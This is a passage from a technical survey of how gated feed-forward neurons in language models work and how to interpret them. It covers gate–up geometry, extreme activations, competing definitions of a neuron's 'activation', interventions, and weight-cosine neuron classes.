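| 60° | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1/3 |
| 90° (orthogonal) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1/4 |
| 180° (opposed) | 0 | −1 | 0 |

When g and u are parallel, the neuron squares its match with one direction and never subtracts its value. With a ReLU gate and g = u, the coefficient is max(0, g·x)², the squared ReLU of NVIDIA's Nemotron models, so the neuron is back to having a single key. Opposed vectors give the same neuron with the sign of every coefficient reversed. (Reversing u and d together turns one case into the other, so the difference is only one of bookkeeping.)

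A neuron behaves least like a single key when g and u are orthogonal. An input that points exactly along g then has u·x = 0 and produces no output, however large g·x is. Among inputs of a given length, the best match for a bilinear neuron lies halfway between g and u. For a SwiGLU neuron, it lies slightly nearer to g, because the sigmoid factor also rises with g·x. A researcher therefore can't determine what makes the neuron respond from the tokens closest to g alone.

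Strictly, the eigenvalues describe only the bilinear neuron, since the sigmoid factor in SwiGLU changes with the input. But the weight-recovery paper shows that the matrix of second derivatives of a SwiGLU neuron's output has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, whose eigenvectors lie in the plane of g and u. These eigenvectors can rotate within that plane as the input changes.

### How far is it a logical AND?

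A natural shorthand is that a gated neuron computes "g and u". This is exact when each projection is 1 if some feature is present in the text and 0 if it is absent. The neuron's product is then 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise for bilinear and ReGLU neurons, while SwiGLU gives 0.73 instead of 1. An ungated ReLU neuron with the key g + u would output 2 for both features but still 1 for either of them alone. It would need a bias of −1 to compute AND, and many models have no biases, whereas a gated neuron can compute AND without one.

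The product stops behaving like an AND when an absent feature gives a negative projection instead of zero. With the gate open, a true AND would give zero for (2, −1), but the SwiGLU neuron gives −1.76. The bilinear neuron is even less like an AND. Its output is positive whenever the two projections have the same sign, so it can't distinguish two features that are both present from two that are both reversed. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024), which studies classifiers of handwritten digits, compares the squared projection on a single eigenvector to an exclusive or. An image that overlaps with only the eigenvector's positive region or only its negative region gives a large response, but one that overlaps with both does not, because the overlaps cancel before the squaring.

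A product also varies by degree, so a strong match on one projection can make up for a weak match on the other. In the worked example, x = (10, 0.2) gives a coefficient of 2.0, higher than the 1.76 for (2, 1), even though its second projection is only 0.2.

Gerstner and Schütze found a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose gate and up vectors point in largely opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.72, and whose value vector concerns the word "again". From the weights, one would expect mostly negative coefficients, and if inputs pointed in all directions equally, only about one in eight would have both projections positive. Yet the neuron often has a positive coefficient. For that to be large, the residual stream has to contain evidence both for and against "again", which is formally a conjunction but hardly what people have in mind when they call a neuron an AND. Many of the strongest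 cases are punctuation marks followed by "meanwhile" or "instead", where the neuron suppresses "again". Gerstner and Schütze suggest that it may keep the model from confusing "again" with these similar words.

### Double checking

People usually think of an AND as combining two different conditions, such as "a verb comes next" and "the text is French". In Gerstner and Schütze's double checking, both vectors test for the same condition. Even orthogonal vectors can do this. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but each has a cosine of about 0.71 with (1, 1). If (1, 1) is the direction of a concept, both projections are high when the concept is present. Two orthogonal vectors cannot both have a higher cosine than this with a third vector, because the squares of their cosines with it add up to at most 1.

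Splitting the test this way narrows it. If g and u both equal (1, 0), the neuron's coefficient is large and positive at some point along every direction in a half-space. If they are orthogonal, the region shrinks to a quadrant. The next table shows how three kinds of neuron respond as the input rotates away from the concept within the plane of g and u, at constant length. Responses are scaled so that the response to the concept itself is 1.

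| Angle from the concept | One key (ReLU) | g and u both along the concept (ReGLU) | g and u orthogonal, 45° either side (ReGLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.50 or 0 |

Past 45°, the orthogonal pair subtracts its value if the input has turned towards g and adds nothing if it has turned towards u. A ReLU neuron still gives half its full response at 60°. The pair's extra selectivity could reduce responses to accidental resemblances, which are common because a residual stream holds far more concepts than it has dimensions.

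The examples come from the last layers of OLMo-7B. One neuron promotes "well" when both of its input vectors indicate that "well" is already a likely next word. Its coefficient was highest on "Oh" in a text that continued "Oh, well". Another promotes "there", and each of its input vectors responds to a different aspect of text where a place word, such as "here" or "therein", would fit. A third promotes "these" when both input vectors indicate that "these" is missing but words like "today" or "nowadays" are likely, which makes sense given the phrase "these days".

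Gerstner and Schütze picked these neurons because they expected them to be interpretable, and they acknowledge that one could accuse them of cherry-picking. They also suggest that double checking may explain why g and u are so often nearly orthogonal in trained models. This argument is weaker than the examples, because two random vectors with 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 or less in magnitude, so g and u would be nearly orthogonal even if training had no effect on the angle between them. Evidence of double checking has to come from both vectors resembling the same third direction, and the case studies show this for a handful of neurons.

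### Growth with the square of the input

A product also grows faster than either factor. Doubling the example input (2, 1) doubles both projections, so the coefficient roughly quadruples when the gate projection is large and positive. Under the same condition, the coefficient of an ungated SiLU neuron with key g only about doubles.

| x | Ungated SiLU, k = g | SwiGLU at x | SwiGLU at −x |
|---|---|---|---|
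| (2, 1) | 1.76 | 1.76 | 0.24 |
| (4, 2) | 3.93 | 7.86 | 0.14 |
| (8, 4) | 8.00 | 31.99 | 0.01 |

On the closed side, the coefficient shrinks instead, since the sigmoid falls faster than the two projections grow.

Inside a model, the normalisation before each feed-forward layer gives x a fixed length. With RMSNorm, a common version, this length is the square root of the number of dimensions, apart from a learned scaling of each coordinate, so it is 64 in a model with 4,096 dimensions. A typical input spreads this length over many directions and projects only weakly on any one of them. An unusual input can put most of it along a single direction, and a neuron with both g and u along that direction then squares the large projection. If the lengths of g and u are fixed, the highest coefficient is twice as large when they are parallel as when they are orthogonal, as the eigenvalues 1 and 0.5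 show. Making g or u longer raises it further.

Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling FP8 training to trillion-token LLMs*, saw both changes happen late in training. They trained a model with the Llama 2 7B design in FP8, a format that stores each number in 8 bits and so covers only a limited range. Earlier FP8 experiments had stopped at 100 billion tokens, but this run diverged after about 200 billion. In a neuron that produced extreme coefficients, the gate and up vectors had almost no correlation early on. Between 125 and 210 billion tokens, the correlation rose sharply and the vectors grew longer. Other neurons developed a strong negative correlation, which can produce coefficients just as large. When they kept only the coefficients in a higher-precision format, training no longer diverged, which is good evidence that the coefficients were the cause.

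They also offer a theorem to explain the alignment. They assume that training penalizes the size of the weights and that the gate's sigmoid is practically flat at every training input. Once training has settled, the conditions reduce to u = Ag and g = Au, with the same symmetric matrix A in both. From this they conclude that g must equal u or −u.

The proof has a gap, because its two equations force g and u to have the same length but not to align. For example, if A is the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and −1, the orthogonal vectors g = (1, 1) and u = (1, −1) satisfy both equations. The weight penalty still gives a reason to expect alignment in many neurons. It grows with |g||u|, which is the sum of the sizes of the two eigenvalues, so training will tend to remove the second eigenvalue from a neuron that only has to detect one direction. The paper's check of the flatness assumption is also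 loose. In the extreme neuron, |g·x| was above 1 for about 99% of tokens, but at 1 the sigmoid still has nearly 80% of its maximum slope. The observed alignment doesn't depend on the theorem, though, and is the stronger part of the paper.

Their remedy, Smooth-SwiGLU, rescales each neuron's linear branch before rounding and undoes the scaling afterwards, so that the coefficients fit the FP8 range. This exchanges scale between u and d, which leaves the layer's function unchanged. With it, they trained a model on 2 trillion tokens and matched a 16-bit run on standard tests.

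### Can a model do without the growth?

In their closed-tail experiments, Ge and colleagues use a gate called MemGLU, which replaces SiLU(t) with a constant times tanh(t)/cosh(t). This curve rises until t is about 0.88 and then falls back towards zero, so a very strong match with g silences the neuron. The coefficient can no longer grow with the square of the input.

In normally trained SwiGLU models, gate pre-activations above 0.88 mattered a great deal. At 30 million parameters, only 5.0% of pre-activations were that high, but they accounted for 54.9% of the total squared size of the coefficients. Capping the gate's output at its value for 0.88, without retraining, raised perplexity by about 13%. Setting the gate to zero above that point multiplied perplexity by 2.6. At 9 million parameters, the same two changes raised perplexity by about 3% and 50%.

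Models trained with MemGLU from the start had almost the same loss as those trained with SwiGLU. The loss was slightly lower with MemGLU at 9 million parameters and with SwiGLU at 30 million, for all three random seeds at each size. Gate pre-activations above 0.88 were still about as common (4.0% at the larger size), but they supplied only 8.6% of the squared coefficients. So the damage from capping a trained model doesn't show that language models need strong matches.

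Besides changing the tail, MemGLU uses a curve that is the same size on both sides of zero with the sign reversed. A negative input, which would close an ordinary gate, therefore lets through as much as a positive input of the same size. For the four inputs of the worked example, the coefficients before the constant are 0.26, −0.26, −0.26 and 0.26, the sign pattern of a bilinear neuron. The near-tie therefore suggests that small models can do without an off position as well. It doesn't show whether, late in training, large models would do worse without the growth, because the longest of these runs used 500 million tokens and the alignment that Fishman and colleagues saw began after 125 billion.

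### Extreme neurons and the idea of one pattern per neuron

Extreme coefficients are common in finished models. Yang, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Mitigating Quantization Errors Due to Activation Spikes in GLU-Based LLMs*, found them in several model families, including Llama, Mistral and Gemma. The coefficients appeared in a few early and late layers and on only a couple of tokens per text, such as the opening marker or the first newline. To test how much these few places mattered, the researchers ranked weight matrices by how uneven their inputs were and rounded the inputs of only four to 8 bits. Rounding the inputs of the top four raised Mistral-7B's perplexity from 8.35 to 69.45, while doing the same for four from the middle of the ranking made no measurable difference. Models with ungated layers had much more moderate coefficients.

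The ungated models still had massive activations, which are very large values in the residual stream. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced how gated layers produce them in Llama 2 7B. In one early feed-forward layer, a few neurons have nearly parallel g and u and unusually large entries in their value vectors. For the affected tokens, SiLU barely changes its inputs, so the layer acts almost like a bilinear one, and a single eigenvalue dominates each of the affected coordinates. Sun and colleagues call the layer a "directional quadratic amplifier". The first token of a text almost always triggers this amplification. In seven models, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first.

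Squaring makes this easy but isn't necessary. When Sun and colleagues trained otherwise identical 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, the largest value in the residual stream was 3,818 with SwiGLU and 3,369 with ungated GELU, at the same perplexity. Presumably the GELU model relies on longer value vectors or on more neurons acting together. Removing the weight penalty from the SwiGLU model raised the figure to 12,275, so the penalty in Fishman and colleagues' theorem can't be the only cause of extreme values. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) also reports that researchers have traced outliers to gated layers in general and to normalisation before each layer, not only to SwiGLU.

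The near-bilinear account also doesn't fit every model. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, tested six models and found that SiLU left its inputs roughly unchanged only in Llama 2 7B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the gate pre-activations and SiLU's outputs for the first token had a cosine similarity of 0.23, which means that many gates were closed. Their explanation starts from one coordinate of x. As this coordinate grows, a neuron with a positive gate weight on it contributes in proportion to its square, and a neuron with a negative gate weight drops out. In Llama-3.2-1B, coordinate 894 was about 8.8 for the first token of a random sequence, while every other coordinate was below 2 in absolute value. Neuron 1417 in the second layer then determined almost the entire output by itself.

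Mao and colleagues say that this coordinate controls the effect, but their intervention suggests a looser connection. They overwrote the coordinate for the first token and measured how much attention later tokens paid to that token in the next layer. The share stayed near 89% when they set the coordinate to −2.5 or higher, including zero, and fell to about 46% only at −7.5 or lower. A high value may be enough to keep the neuron active, but other coordinates can evidently do so without it.

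Neuron 1417 fits the key-value formula perfectly, but the usual interpretation of that formula describes it poorly. The neuron detects a pattern and writes a fixed vector, but the pattern is roughly "first token", regardless of the text's content, and the vector isn't much of a prediction of the next word. Sun and colleagues found that massive activations stay in the residual stream through the middle layers, where they help to draw attention to the first token, and that late layers cancel them by writing opposite values. Projecting such a value vector onto the vocabulary would probably produce a list of tokens unrelated to what the neuron does.

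Extreme neurons don't even correspond one-to-one with patterns. Two neurons have the same function in Llama 2 7B, and three do in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Their value vectors point in almost the same direction, up to sign, so switching off one neuron may have little visible effect. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, describe a similar effect in a 70-billion-parameter model asked to name the capital of France. The probability of "Paris" was 74% after they masked one critical unit, 46% after two, and practically zero after three. Their "neurons" are not hidden units as defined here, since they count over a billion of them in a 72-billion-parameter model, and the critical ones mostly belong to the down projection. But the result suggests that judging importance one unit at a time can be misleading.

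Squaring also makes it harder to find a neuron's pattern by the standard method of collecting the texts with the highest coefficients. On the other tokens of Mao and colleagues' example, coordinate 894 had a magnitude of at most about 1, so its contribution to a squared match was more than 70 times smaller than on the first token. If neuron 1417 also responded to some ordinary feature of language, first tokens would fill the top of its list and hide that response. Leaving out the first position helps, and so does sampling texts from the whole range of coefficients.

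## Which number should be called the neuron's activation?

In an ungated ReLU layer, a single number measures both how well the input matched the key and how much of the value the neuron wrote. A gated neuron computes several numbers, and one can be large while another is close to zero. Researchers use the word "activation" for at least three of them, sometimes without giving a formula. Two groups can therefore disagree about whether a neuron is active on the same text only because they define activation differently.

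### Six candidates

The table lists the numbers one can record for a single neuron at a single token. Its last column shows what happens to each number when one flips the signs of both u and d, or doubles u and halves d. Neither change affects what the layer computes.

| Quantity | Formula | Question it answers | Reverse u and d / double u and halve d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pre-activation | g·x | What did the gate vector detect? | same / same |
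| Activated gate | SiLU(g·x) | How far is the gate open? | same / same |
| Up projection | u·x | What did the up vector detect? | changes sign / doubles |
| Coefficient | SiLU(g·x)(u·x) | How many copies of d did the neuron write? | changes sign / doubles |
| Contribution length | size of the coefficient × ‖d‖ | How big was the change to the residual stream? | same / same |
| Attribution score | coefficient × (d·∇y) | How much did the neuron matter for the output y? | same / same |

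In the attribution formula, y is a number that depends on the model's output, such as the log-probability of one token. The gradient ∇y lists how fast y changes with each coordinate of the residual stream just after the layer. A neuron can have a high score for one choice of y and zero for another, so the claim that a neuron mattered is incomplete unless y is specified.

Attribution scores take little compute. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, a 2026 paper on models that get stuck repeating themselves, multiplies each coefficient by the gradient of the looping token's log-probability. This scores every neuron in a layer with one forward and one backward pass, whereas switching the neurons off one at a time would take a separate run for each. But the score is only a linear estimate of the effect of switching a neuron off. The researchers used it to find candidates and chose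 their final edits by letting the model generate full texts. They also reversed the sign, so a positive score marks a neuron whose removal would make the loop more likely.

Tracing attribution back through the neuron to its inputs is harder because the neuron multiplies two terms that both depend on those inputs. A common method multiplies each input by the coefficient's gradient with respect to that input, then adds up the results. For a bilinear neuron, this gives 2(g·x)(u·x), twice the coefficient, because the method counts the full product once for each factor. For a SwiGLU neuron with g·x = 3 and u·x = 2, the total is 12.2, although the coefficient is 5.7. *ADAG* (2026), which traces how earlier neurons contribute to later ones, uses a modified backward pass that makes such scores add up correctly without changing the model's output.

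### Three invented neurons

The numbers below are made up. They describe three neurons at the same token, with the length of ∇y set to 1.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g·x | 4 | 2 | 1 | A |
| SiLU(g·x) | 3.93 | 1.76 | 0.73 | A |
| u·x | 0.5 | 3 | −4 | B (C by size) |
| Coefficient | 1.96 | 5.28 | −2.92 | B |
| ‖d‖ | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | |
| Contribution length | 1.96 | 2.64 | 5.85 | C |
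| d·∇y | 0.9 | −0.05 | −0.2 | |
| Attribution score | 1.77 | −0.26 | 0.58 | A |

Neuron A has the best gate match but writes the least. Neuron B has the largest coefficient but lowers y only slightly. Neuron C has a negative coefficient and changes the residual stream the most. Its value vector points slightly away from the direction that raises y, so subtracting it raises y a little. A researcher who keeps only the "top neuron" at this token could pick any of the three, depending on the measure used to rank them.

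The same thing happens when we compare one neuron across many texts. A list of texts ranked by g·x will include tokens like A's, where the gate is wide open but the neuron writes little because u·x is small. A list ranked by the coefficient leaves these out. It also leaves out every text where the gate is closed, unless u·x is very large.

Leaving out closed gates can hide a neuron's clearest pattern. Gerstner and Schütze used their GLUScope tool to revisit the OLMo-7B neuron whose value vector concerns "again". Among texts where both projections are positive, the top two tokens were "door" and the end of "volcanoes", with no obvious pattern. The texts that fit "again", such as "once" before "again", had both projections negative. Their coefficients are positive, but small because SiLU never goes below −0.28. Gerstner and Schütze point out that a list of the largest coefficients would have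 missed these texts.

(This neuron also shows why signs need a convention. GLUScope gives it mostly negative coefficients, while their earlier paper emphasised its positive ones. The two accounts agree about when the neuron suppresses "again", so they evidently orient u and d in opposite ways.)

### What recent papers record

Most of the recent papers that define the term use the coefficient, as Ye and colleagues do. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) uses this definition for models that process images and text, as does *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) for protein models, citing Geva and colleagues. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) calls the coefficients themselves the layer's "neurons" and describes their typical distribution as having a sharp peak at zero and long tails on both sides.

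Sometimes the definition is hard to find. In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that track how story-like a text is. They mention only "activation values" in the main text, and the appendix gives the formula for an ungated layer. They explain later that for Llama and Gemma they recorded the input to the down projection, which is the coefficient.

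They averaged this number over each text's tokens and kept neurons whose average correlated at 0.5 or higher with the text's story rating. They left "anti-narrative" neurons, with correlations of −0.5 or lower, for future work. The two groups differ in kind in GPT-2, which is ungated, but in the gated models the sign of the correlation depends on the arbitrary orientation of u and d, so the rule excludes neurons of the same kind as those it keeps. Averaging signed coefficients also hides any neuron that adds d at some tokens of a story and subtracts it about equally at others.

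A smaller group of papers uses the gate. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, treat each gate vector as a neuron and record g·x. They look for neurons where the distribution of g·x over ordinary text is far from a bell curve. Setting only the negative values to zero in about 1% of neurons damaged the models' grammar. g·x is the natural choice for studying negative values because SiLU maps all negative inputs to a narrow range and gives some different negative inputs the same output.

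Zhao, Koehn and colleagues (2026) used the activated gate as the activation in *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*. They played emotional speech in several languages to four models and counted how often each neuron's activated gate was above zero. They called a neuron an anger neuron, for example, if this happened more often for anger than for any other emotion, by a margin that put the neuron in the top 0.5%. Counting how often g·x was above zero would give the same result, since SiLU(t) is positive exactly when t is.

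Their count ignores u·x, so a neuron that opens for angry speech and then adds d half the time and subtracts it the other half would score as well as one that always adds it. Even so, switching off the selected groups made the models worse at recognising the target emotion, and amplifying them helped. It would be useful to know whether a count based on the coefficient would find smaller or more effective groups.

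### "Mostly positive" gates that are mostly closed

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, break a neuron's weight vectors into directions that correspond to groups of tokens. Their main input-side tests use the gate vector rather than the up vector because "the gating activation is mostly positive", which simplifies the analysis. But counts in trained models show that most gates are closed at a typical token.

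Both can be true if "mostly" refers to size. Suppose a neuron's gate pre-activation is −1 at 80 tokens and 3 at 20 tokens, so the gate is open at only 20% of the tokens. The activated gate is −0.27 at each closed token and 2.86 at each open one, so the open tokens account for 73% of its total absolute value and 97% of its sum of squares.

The small SwiGLU models that Ge and colleagues trained show a similar imbalance. At 30 million parameters, the few gate pre-activations above 0.88 accounted for 50.9% of the activated gates' total squared size. At 9 million, only 2.7% of pre-activations were that high, but they accounted for 33.7%.

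The choice of texts also matters. Avrahamy and colleagues test their directions on the 1,000 inputs that activate each neuron most, where the gate will nearly always be open. But if "mostly positive" describes how often g·x is above zero across ordinary text, it would be wrong for most neurons. The main text gives no formula for "activation" and no count, so it's hard to tell which meaning they intended. Their reason for starting with the gate still makes sense if they want to explain a neuron's strong responses.

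### Switching off, clamping and steering

Switching a neuron off is the only edit for which the choice of number hardly matters. Setting g·x, SiLU(g·x), u·x or the coefficient to zero removes the neuron's contribution. Replacing d with a vector of zeros, as the repetition-loop study does, also removes it but leaves the coefficient unchanged.

Some other gated layers are exceptions. In the original GLU, the sigmoid of zero is 0.5, so setting g·x to zero leaves the gate half open. gpt-oss adds 1 to u·x, so a neuron with u·x set to zero still writes its value in proportion to the gate.

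For any other edit, the results depend on which number the researcher changes. The table shows a SwiGLU neuron's coefficient after different edits, at one token where the gate is open and one where it is closed.

| Edit | g·x = 3, u·x = −2 | g·x = −1, u·x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −5.72 | −0.54 |
| Set any one of the numbers to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Set g·x to zero only if negative | −5.72 | 0 |
| Set u·x to zero only if negative | 0 | −0.54 |
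| Set the coefficient to zero only if negative | 0 | 0 |
| Double SiLU(g·x), u·x or the coefficient | −11.43 | −1.08 |
| Double g·x | −11.97 | −0.48 |

Kong and colleagues clamp negative values of g·x. This removes the neuron's output when its gate is closed and leaves the rest unchanged, including cases where the neuron strongly subtracts d. Clamping negative coefficients would remove those cases too. Both edits can be described as "removing the negative activations", and a reader who confuses them will draw the wrong conclusion about what the model depends on.

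Doubling a neuron's activation can also mean doubling its gate before or after the nonlinearity. Zhao and colleagues multiply the activated gate by 1 + α, which multiplies the coefficient by the same factor. Doubling g·x before the nonlinearity has nearly the same effect as doubling the activated gate when g·x is large and positive. When g·x is strongly negative, doubling it moves SiLU's output closer to zero, so the neuron writes less.

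Some researchers set a neuron to its average instead of zero, which keeps later layers closer to their usual inputs, but the effect depends on which number they average. Suppose g·x is always 3 and u·x alternates between 2 and −2. The average coefficient is zero, so setting the coefficient to its average switches the neuron off, while setting the activated gate to its average changes nothing.

Steering, which means changing activations to push a model's behaviour in some direction, has the same problem. One way to make a neuron promote a concept is to set its coefficient to 5.72 at every token, which adds 5.72d each time. Setting g·x to 3 instead would add 5.72d where u·x is 2 and subtract 5.72d where u·x is −2. Multiplying the coefficient by a factor greater than 1 enlarges the neuron's existing contribution, whether positive or negative, and has no effect where the coefficient is zero.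 Steering by the gate or by multiplication is therefore better for testing what a neuron normally does, while setting the coefficient is better for testing how its value vector affects the output.

The ambiguity is sometimes harmless. To check that a direction is responsible for a neuron's response, Avrahamy and colleagues remove it from the gate vector and divide the new activation by the old one. If the activation is the coefficient, u·x appears in both values and cancels, so the ratio is the same as for the activated gate. The pre-activation g·x gives a different ratio. If the edit lowers g·x from 3 to 0.5, the ratio is 0.17 for the pre-activation and 0.11 for the other two.

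### Direct comparisons

No study seems to have compared all six numbers by how well they help people understand neurons. Ye and colleagues come closest. They tested correcting for the length of the value vector d, and it made no difference even when they kept only the ten highest values at each token (accuracy was 0.832 both ways in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B). The vector's length therefore probably has little effect on which neurons rank highest in that layer.

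Research on making models faster provides more evidence. If a program can tell early which neurons matter for a token, it doesn't need to load the weights of the others. So researchers rank neurons by some number, keep only the top few, and measure how much worse the model performs.

The size of the coefficient is the best guide to which neurons to keep. *Prox* kept the 30% of neurons with the largest coefficients, and perplexity rose by less than 3% in most of the models it tested. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, also found that models tolerate the most pruning when neurons are selected by the coefficient. *FloE* (2025), which measures the error in the layer's output, found that the coefficient is at least as good as the up projection, and that both are better than the activated gate.

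It is less settled whether the gate or the up projection ranks neurons better. In *SGA-Sparse*, Yin and Li (2026) dropped 85% of the neurons in each layer of Llama-3.2-3B without retraining. Ranking neurons by the size of u·x gave an average accuracy 9.8 percentage points higher than ranking them by the size of SiLU(g·x). Szatkowski and colleagues saw little difference between the two in most models, but they were looking for the point where a model loses 1% of its performance. The results may be compatible, since the gap in Yin and Li's tests becomes substantial only once half the neurons are dropped.

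Yin and Li explain the gap by noting that the gate can be small while u·x is large, so ranking by the gate discards important neurons. This doesn't explain why the up projection does better, because ranking by u·x has the same problem when u·x is small and the gate is large. In their next experiment, they continued training the model with most neurons switched off at each token, choosing which neurons to keep by the gate in some runs and by the up projection in others. At 85% sparsity, the gate overtook the up projection after about 2.5 billion tokens of training and was 1.5 points ahead at 10 billion. The better signal therefore depends on how the model was trained and can't be worked out from the SwiGLU formula.

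Even the coefficient is an imperfect guide to which neurons can be dropped. *Activation Sparsity with Weight Approximation for Faster LLM Decoding on Offloaded Weights* (2026) points out that the error also depends on the directions of the missing value vectors. If two neurons make large, opposite contributions, dropping both adds no error, but dropping only one does. *WINA* (2025) uses the weights to help choose what to keep in any layer, gated or not.

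These tests favour the coefficient partly because they measure how much a neuron contributes, which is what the coefficient is for. They don't show that the coefficient's top texts are easier to interpret than those of g·x or u·x.

Attribution studies face a related choice between scoring the hidden neurons and scoring the coordinates of the layer's output vector. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) finds that explaining the behaviour of Gemma-2 models takes far fewer neurons than output coordinates. The neuron scores vary more and include more outliers, so a few neurons account for more of the total effect. The output scores are also heavily concentrated in the last two layers, while the neuron scores are spread more evenly through the model.

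### What to report

The coefficient is the best default meaning of "activation" because it multiplies the value vector and most of these papers already use the word that way. The other numbers have their own names, and using those names adds only a few words.

Two sentences in a methods section would prevent most of the confusion described above: "A neuron's activation is SiLU(g·x)(u·x), not multiplied by the length of d. We rank neurons by the absolute value of their activation, averaged over all tokens except the first." The second sentence matters as much as the first because signed and absolute rankings can select different neurons, and the first token's extreme values can dominate an average.

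For an intervention, readers need to know which number the researchers changed, whether they changed it before or after the nonlinearity, and what value they gave it. For an attribution score, readers need to know what y is and what a positive score means.

Anyone who reports the sign of a coefficient should also say how they oriented u and d. One possible convention is to orient them so that u·x is positive on average when the gate is open. If that average is close to zero, the choice is arbitrary, and publishing the top tokens of d with the results lets readers check the orientation.

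## What do the weights of trained gated neurons show?

A neuron's weights, unlike its activations, don't depend on which texts a researcher runs through the model. The gate vector g, the up vector u and the value vector d all have the same dimension as the residual stream, so comparing them shows whether a neuron writes in a direction that it also reads. In a large share of neurons, d is far more similar to u than would be expected by chance. If neurons mostly looked up something new, d would usually have little in common with g or u.

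Gerstner and Schütze made this comparison in 2025 for every neuron in 12 gated models from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. They used the cosine between two vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The calculation takes less than a minute per model.

### Three cosines and six classes

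Each neuron has three cosines: gate–up, gate–value and up–value. Reversing both u and d leaves the neuron's function unchanged but flips the sign of the first two cosines, so only the sign of the up–value cosine is meaningful on its own. Gerstner and Schütze sort neurons by this cosine and by the absolute value of the gate–value cosine, with a threshold of 0.5 for both. The last column of the table gives each class's share of the 352,256 neurons in OLMo-7B, including the variants they label atypical.

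| Class | Up–value cosine | Size of gate–value cosine | Effect when the gate is open | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | strengthens a direction that g and u both read | 0.07% |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | strengthens what u reads, on a condition set by g | 34.7% |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | weakens a direction that g and u both read | 0.24% |
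| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | weakens what u reads, on a condition set by g | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | −0.5 to 0.5 | above 0.5 | raises or lowers what g reads, by an amount set by u | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | −0.5 to 0.5 | below 0.5 | writes mostly in a direction that neither reads | 54.6% |

The algebra is simplest for an idealised conditional enrichment neuron, in which u and d are the same vector of length one and g is perpendicular to it. The neuron adds SiLU(g·x)(u·x)u to the stream. Leaving normalisation aside, the amount of u in the stream goes from u·x to

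(u·x)(1 + SiLU(g·x))

The gate sets how much the neuron amplifies the existing component along u. When g·x = 1, SiLU gives 0.73, so the neuron makes that component 73% larger, whatever its sign. A u·x of 2 becomes 3.46, and a u·x of −2 becomes −3.46.

An idealised conditional depletion neuron has d = −u, which turns the plus sign into a minus. With g·x = 1, 27% of the component remains. With g·x = 3, the component becomes −1.86 times its original value, so a "depletion" neuron can also reverse the component's sign.

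In an idealised proportional change neuron, g and d are the same and u is perpendicular to them. If g·x is 3, the gate outputs 2.86, which the neuron multiplies by u·x. It therefore adds 1.43d when u·x is 0.5 and subtracts 1.43d when u·x is −0.5.

### Where the classes occur

In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of neurons fall outside the orthogonal output class, meaning that they write substantially along or against a direction they read. The share reaches about 50% in layers 7–11 of 28. More than 80% of these neurons belong to the conditional enrichment class.

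Conditional enrichment dominates the early-middle layers of all 12 models. Fewer late-layer neurons pass the threshold, and those that do are often proportional change or depletion neurons. The median up–value cosine, which covers every neuron and needs no threshold, follows the same course. It peaks in the early-middle layers and later drops below zero, so that most late neurons write at least slightly against what their up vector reads. (Work on the ungated GPT-2 and OPT found such neurons mostly in early layers.)

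The models differ more in the details. In one Yi model, 68% of first-layer neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. Their share then falls to almost zero before rising to about 25% in layers 11–17. OLMo-1B has unusually many conditional depletion neurons, peaking at 1,418 out of 8,192 in layer 9 of 16.

Chance can't account for cosines this high. Llama-3.2-3B's residual stream has 3,072 dimensions, and the cosine between two random vectors in that many dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 0.018, so 0.5 is nearly 28 times the typical value. By contrast, the gate–up cosine is close to zero for most neurons, as it would be for random vectors.

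The class boundaries are much less well supported than the resemblance. When Gerstner and Schütze plotted individual neurons by their cosines, they found no separate cluster with all cosines near zero. Many orthogonal output neurons belong to the same clouds of points as the enrichment or depletion neurons but fall on the other side of the threshold. A threshold of 0.4 or 0.6 would change the headline percentage, but the median would still change across the layers in the same way.

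The threshold is also permissive. A value vector with a cosine of 0.5 to u has only a quarter of its squared length along u, and the rest is orthogonal to u. Almost no neurons come close to the idealised versions above. Gerstner and Schütze conclude that these neurons add new but related information along with what was already present, so they prefer the term "enrichment" to "amplification".

### "Review", "well" and "when"

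To see how neurons in each class behave in use, Gerstner and Schütze examined one OLMo-7B neuron per class. They considered only neurons whose value vectors clearly favour or suppress a few tokens, and in most classes chose the most extreme one. They then searched 20 million tokens of training text for each neuron's highest and lowest coefficients.

| Neuron | Class | Gate–up | Gate–value | Up–value | Highest and lowest coefficient |
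|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "review" | enrichment | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 13.75 and −2.25 |
| "well" | conditional enrichment | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 18.63 and −3.66 |
| "when" | proportional change | −0.45 | 0.58 | −0.42 | 2.67 and −6.14 |

All three vectors of the "review" neuron point roughly towards the word "review". When that prediction is already in the residual stream, the neuron strengthens it. Its highest coefficient occurred at the line break between an e-book's description and the heading "Reviews".

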